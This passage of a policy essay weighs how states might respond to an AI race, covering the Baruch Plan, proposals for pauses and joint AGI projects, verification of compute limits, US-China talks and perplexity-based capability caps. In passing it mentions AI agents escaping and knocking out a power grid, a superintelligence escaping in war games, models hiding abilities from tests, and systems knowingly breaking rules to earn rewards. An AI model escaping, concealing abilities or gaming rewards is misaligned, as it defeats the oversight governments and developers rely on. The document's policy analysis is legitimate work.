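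Some countries reduce the risk by keeping an alternative ready. Japan has no bomb program, but it has tons of separated plutonium from its civilian power program and the engineers to make a bomb fairly quickly. Similarly, a country could use American AI models but keep data centers at home, along with copies of good open-weight models and people who know how to run them. This costs far less than competing at the frontier. It could make an ordinary threat to cut off service much less frightening, though it wouldn't save the country from a hostile superintelligence.

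China's position is different because it could depend only on the United States, its main rival, and no outside power could protect it if the United States broke its word. China depended on Soviet nuclear help in the 1950s, but that help ended when the Soviet experts went home. If China were ahead, the United States would probably be just as unwilling to trust Chinese protection.

### What would work in time

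If superintelligence arrived a year after the first clear signs of an intelligence explosion, most of these responses would be too slow unless they had begun much earlier.

| Response | Past example | What it could do within a year | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program | Soviet Union, 4 years; China, 5 years after losing Soviet help | Very little if starting from scratch | The leader keeps improving |
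| Stealing weights | Soviet spies at Los Alamos | Give the state the leader's current model | Too few chips, and the model ages quickly |
| Distillation | Chinese labs and American models | Narrow the gap with released models | The leader keeps its best models secret |
| Renting or smuggling chips | Pakistan's centrifuges, over 10 years | Add some compute if the channels already exist | Tighter enforcement |
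| Withholding minerals or machines | Rare earths, about six weeks | Put pressure on the leader's government | Installed chips keep working |
| Spreading open models | American reactor fuel | Little that it hadn't already done | Users keep what they have downloaded |
| Larger nuclear force | China's arsenal, tripled in 4 years | Put existing weapons on higher alert | It may not deter, or may start a war by accident |
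| Independence from an ally | Britain, nearly 6 years | Little, except from data centers it already has | A weaker AI may not deter a stronger one |
| Accepting protection | West Germany and Japan | Secure an agreement, perhaps within weeks | The protector changes its mind |

The slow responses have to start before anyone knows whether they are necessary. A government that thinks there is even a modest chance of an American monopoly in 2030 has good reason to build chip factories and missile silos now. Building them makes its intentions harder to judge, because a country preparing to survive a race does many of the same things as one trying to win it. China's chip program, for example, is consistent both with the view that Beijing mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy and with a secret plan for superintelligence.

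The dispute over American export controls is also partly about timing. According to Rhodium Group, one side, which includes Anthropic, believes the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can improve itself without human help. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, argued instead that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) supports Huang's view on historical grounds, since export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

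Both sides could be right, depending on how fast AI improves. If it improves gradually, China has until the 2030s to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a protected market. If an intelligence explosion comes in the next few years, Chinese factories won't be ready and the controls could matter enormously. But China would then have few peaceful ways left to protect itself, since a secret project would also give it no models to distill. The controls would therefore be most effective when China had the most reason to use its spies, hackers and nuclear weapons.

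## Whether an offer could succeed where a demand fails

A leading state could make its rival less afraid by offering limits on both sides, a role in the project, or a share of what the project produces. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union turned it down.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. It came from a group of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programs, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself.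 Any government that enriched uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium early on and then hand over its mines and plants. The United States would have released information in steps, but it could have kept making bombs in the meantime and would have given them up only once the whole system was working.

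Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, and the talks petered out over the next few years.

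Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Foreign surveyors would have learned where Soviet industry was, which American bomber crews badly wanted to know. Washington's friends would have had a majority in the authority, and without a veto Moscow couldn't have stopped them from voting to punish the Soviet Union. If the United States had changed its mind halfway through, the Soviet Union would have given up its program while the Americans still had their bombs. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

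Historians disagree about whether any version could have worked. Melvyn Leffler and others have questioned whether Washington was seriously seeking an agreement. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was willing to take the risks an agreement would have required. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had approached him earlier and more openly. Holloway is probably right, since Stalin had started his crash program ten months before Baruch spoke. But nobody made Stalin an offer that required the Americans to give something up at the start, so this failure doesn't prove that every offer to a determined rival must fail.

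Both proposals were flawed because each left one country dependent on the other's goodwill, the Soviet Union until the last stage of Baruch's plan and the United States from the start of Gromyko's. Carrying out an agreement in stages also gives a government many chances to change its mind. If the leading state has a 10% chance of backing out at each of five stages, it reaches the end only 59% of the time. A weaker state that makes all its concessions early therefore has a 41% chance of not getting everything it was promised in return. Iran, for example, shipped out most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States withdrew three years later.

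Both sides can reduce this danger by giving things up in small, matching steps. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles over three years, with each country's inspectors watching the other. But they already had those missiles and could count them. A leading state close to superintelligence would be giving up something nobody has built yet, and the last step might be worth more than all the others combined.

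### A one-month pause

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks and economic data, would decide when the explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance that, when this happened, it would pause frontier AI development for one month and hold a convention. Any country that verifiably paused too, and didn't steal model weights or take similarly aggressive action, could send delegates. They would draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

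Pausing for a month would set the United States back very little. A month is around a sixth of the usual estimate of its lead over China, and it would lose that time only if China kept working. The United States would also have to act first, which Baruch's plan did not require. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could hold the government to its promise by agreeing beforehand to stop work if it reneged.

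The weaker state wouldn't get much either. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still dominate the convention, and he acknowledges the objection that it might soon be too powerful for any treaty to bind. He replies that it might choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could move further development into an international project. The first reply would hardly satisfy Beijing. The second is more promising, but it would give delegates only a month to design a shared superintelligence project from scratch.

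### A joint project and a share of the proceeds

MacAskill published a design for such a project the same day, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more existing labs, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

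The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down every data center. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed.

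Washington would give up exclusive control of the most powerful technology it had ever built in return for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill thinks Washington might need persuading, and suggests that the other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Those founders are largely the same countries that have the most leverage early and almost none once the chips are installed.

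This offer is fairly generous to allies, but China's position would be much weaker. It could not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to let it. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join later. China could buy some of the remaining equity, or stay outside as a country "in good standing" by not training frontier models. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity.

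The draft reserves 10% of the project for all countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its share would be a little under 1%. If the project made the world extremely rich, even that might be more than China's whole economy produces now. But an equity share can't protect a country from the majority shareholder, and the promise about sovereignty would depend on the countries that held the switches.

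Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents the satellite organization as proof that a multilateral commercial project can work. It worked for its members, though they privatized it in 2001. But the Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it founded a rival system, Intersputnik, with its allies. Nobody minded much, because a second satellite network threatened no one, whereas a second superintelligence project would be what the first was meant to prevent.

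### Slowing down together

The third kind of offer is a limit on both sides, the strictest being a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The leading state would have to stop trying to win while the halt lasted, and Barnett and Scher think the necessary safety research could take decades. They also list "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks, because somebody eventually has to decide how to resume.

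AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a less restrictive agreement called Plan A. It tells a story in which the American government acts wisely and everyone else acts as they realistically would. In the story, the United States and China agree to stop an intelligence explosion that would have produced superintelligence in 2030, delaying it until 2040.

The two countries first declare their chips and pause new training. They then move the chips to data centers that the other country's auditors can visit, and resume training under a limit on capability that they raise together. Companies must publish their research methods but not their model weights. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and they use it to work out how to control smarter AI. Other countries get access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for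 following the rules.

Plan A addresses the problem of stages by giving each country leverage over the other. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that America would put its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, each country could quickly seize or destroy the other's data centers. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep running. Neither country would have to trust the other to finish the last stage, because if the agreement failed, both would lose most of the computing power they had added since it began.

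This deal would require far more of the United States than MacAskill's proposals do. By 2040, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80% to 35%, China's would rise from 8% to 20%, and China would have seen all the American labs' methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, argues that China might accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States has less to gain because it is ahead.

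Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agrees that Washington is probably less likely than Beijing to want a deal. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that Americans should still want one, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could end American democracy and because other countries might go to war to stop it. He doesn't think Beijing is ready either, because he suspects that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to win in the long run. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

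The most damaging criticism is Tom Davidson's, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, compute keeps growing during the slowdown, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (365 days ÷ 5²) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 days ÷ 5⁴). So a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have almost no time to react.

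Davidson also doubts that either side would destroy the data centers. If the United States cheated, China could respond by destroying American compute, but it would lose its own as well. Each country would be left with the older chips it had kept in storage, and China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth. Retaliating would therefore hurt China more than the United States. To be fully effective, the destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

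He would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly, although he isn't sure this is safer. A freeze would avoid the buildup, and governments could add chips later if needed, but they would find it very hard to scrap chips they already had. However, better software is much easier to hide than a data center, so his alternative would rely more on limits to software progress, the part of an agreement that is hardest to verify.

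### What inspectors could check

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping to agreed limits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, says that governments can already check, or soon could, how much computing power a country has, where it is, and whether it is being used to train models or to run them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification options sets out three goals: tracking chips, confirming that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of finished models.

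| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Inspections, factory and sales records | Smuggled or hidden chips |
| Size of data centers | Satellite pictures of cooling and power equipment | What the chips are doing |
| Large training runs | Monitoring devices, slow cables between chips | Small runs, and training methods that need little communication |
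| Dangerous abilities | Supervised tests of each model | Abilities that a model hides or developers add later |
| Better algorithms | Published research, whistleblowers, spies | Almost anything a few researchers keep to themselves |

The slow cables rely on a difference between training a model and using it. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange updates, but chips answering customers' questions can work in small separate groups. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It points out that chips with slow connections can serve customers but can't do much training with 2025 methods. This may not hold for later methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time generating practice answers, and the chips doing this look a lot like chips serving customers.

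Tracing the chips would be easier. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of them. By the estimates used earlier, the United States may have 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China perhaps 6 million, so about 650,000 would go untraced in the United States and 90,000 in China. The American figure is slightly more than SpaceXAI's entire supply a year earlier, while the untraced Chinese chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 80 days. If the same share went untraced in both countries, China would therefore have much more to worry about than the United States.

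The project estimates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, then after about four years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them could do when the agreement began (3⁴ = 81, and 1 ÷ 0.015 is about 67). Plan A's ban on dangerous algorithms should slow this progress, but its open research would give a secret project most of the methods it needed. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting data centers would not help then.

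Smuggling makes the problem worse in a way that export controls can't fix. Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where all its smuggled chips are. Then, like Iraq in 2003, it couldn't prove that it had declared everything even if it wanted to, and Washington would probably assume it was lying.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that arms control has worked under those conditions. The conditions may hold for a secret national project on its own site, but they don't hold for today's labs, which use the same chips to serve customers and to develop their next models.

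Simple numerical limits have similar problems. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that a Chinese technical framework and a bipartisan American draft bill both single out models trained with roughly the same amount of compute. It suggests a shared threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with tests of the models' capabilities. The similarity is encouraging, but a limit on compute alone would already miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that compute totals reveal too little to catch a cheater.

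How much a state needs to trust its rival therefore depends on what the agreement limits. A limit on new data centers requires very little trust, because the state can see them and has months to respond. A limit on training requires more, since somebody has to install and guard the monitoring devices. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at under $10 billion, and the technology would take a year or two to get ready. For a ban on better algorithms, the state would have to trust its rival almost completely, or ensure that a secret discovery was useless without a large number of declared chips.

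### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are a long way from any of this, but they have started talking. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If a Chinese power grid failed because an American lab's AI agents had escaped, US officials could explain the cause before China concluded that it was under attack.

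Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In a December column, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the Chinese account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

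These accounts are compatible, but they don't describe an agreement that anyone could verify. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions also doesn't limit how capable AI may become, so both governments could keep it while racing to superintelligence.

Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Taken literally, that condition would allow MacAskill's joint project, which would keep the United States in front, and even Plan A, which would leave it with more compute than China. But Trump also said that month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and an administration that boasts of its lead is unlikely to accept a near tie. Trump could more easily accept limits that slowed both countries about equally.

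Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it. He argues that the United States would lose less ground to China than people expect, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. Chinese labs have suffered delays since American companies improved their defenses against distillation, which suggests that he is partly right. If he is, the United States could make the first concession, which it refused to do in 1946, without giving up much of its lead.

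He also finds some hope in the roughly 100 war games that his group has run. The American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down their AI systems together, though usually only after a superintelligence has already escaped. Like the other exercises, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments should work out the terms in advance, since they may have no time to build monitoring devices during an emergency.

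### Limits on capability

American labs have begun to discuss limits of their own. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit over time. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but the agreement would be among companies, and no rival government would hold a switch.

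Such a limit needs a measure. The one they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that comes next, and the perplexity is:

exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 the next time, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. The measure gives a single number, and it has improved steadily as models have become more capable.

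Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks for rewards. The last objection is especially serious because labs measure perplexity on a base model, before they train it to carry out tasks. A lab at the limit could leave its base model alone and keep improving the finished system through reinforcement learning. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards, and sometimes knowingly break rules to do so. The limit is meant to keep AI under control, but it could lead labs to do more of the training that makes this difficult.

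Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, since a sudden drop would alert other labs to a breakthrough. It would be harder to use between governments. An inspector would need access to the rival's base model and a test text that was not in its training data. The result would also depend on the text. A Chinese model might predict Chinese novels very well and OpenAI's code badly, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the test before they could agree on a limit.
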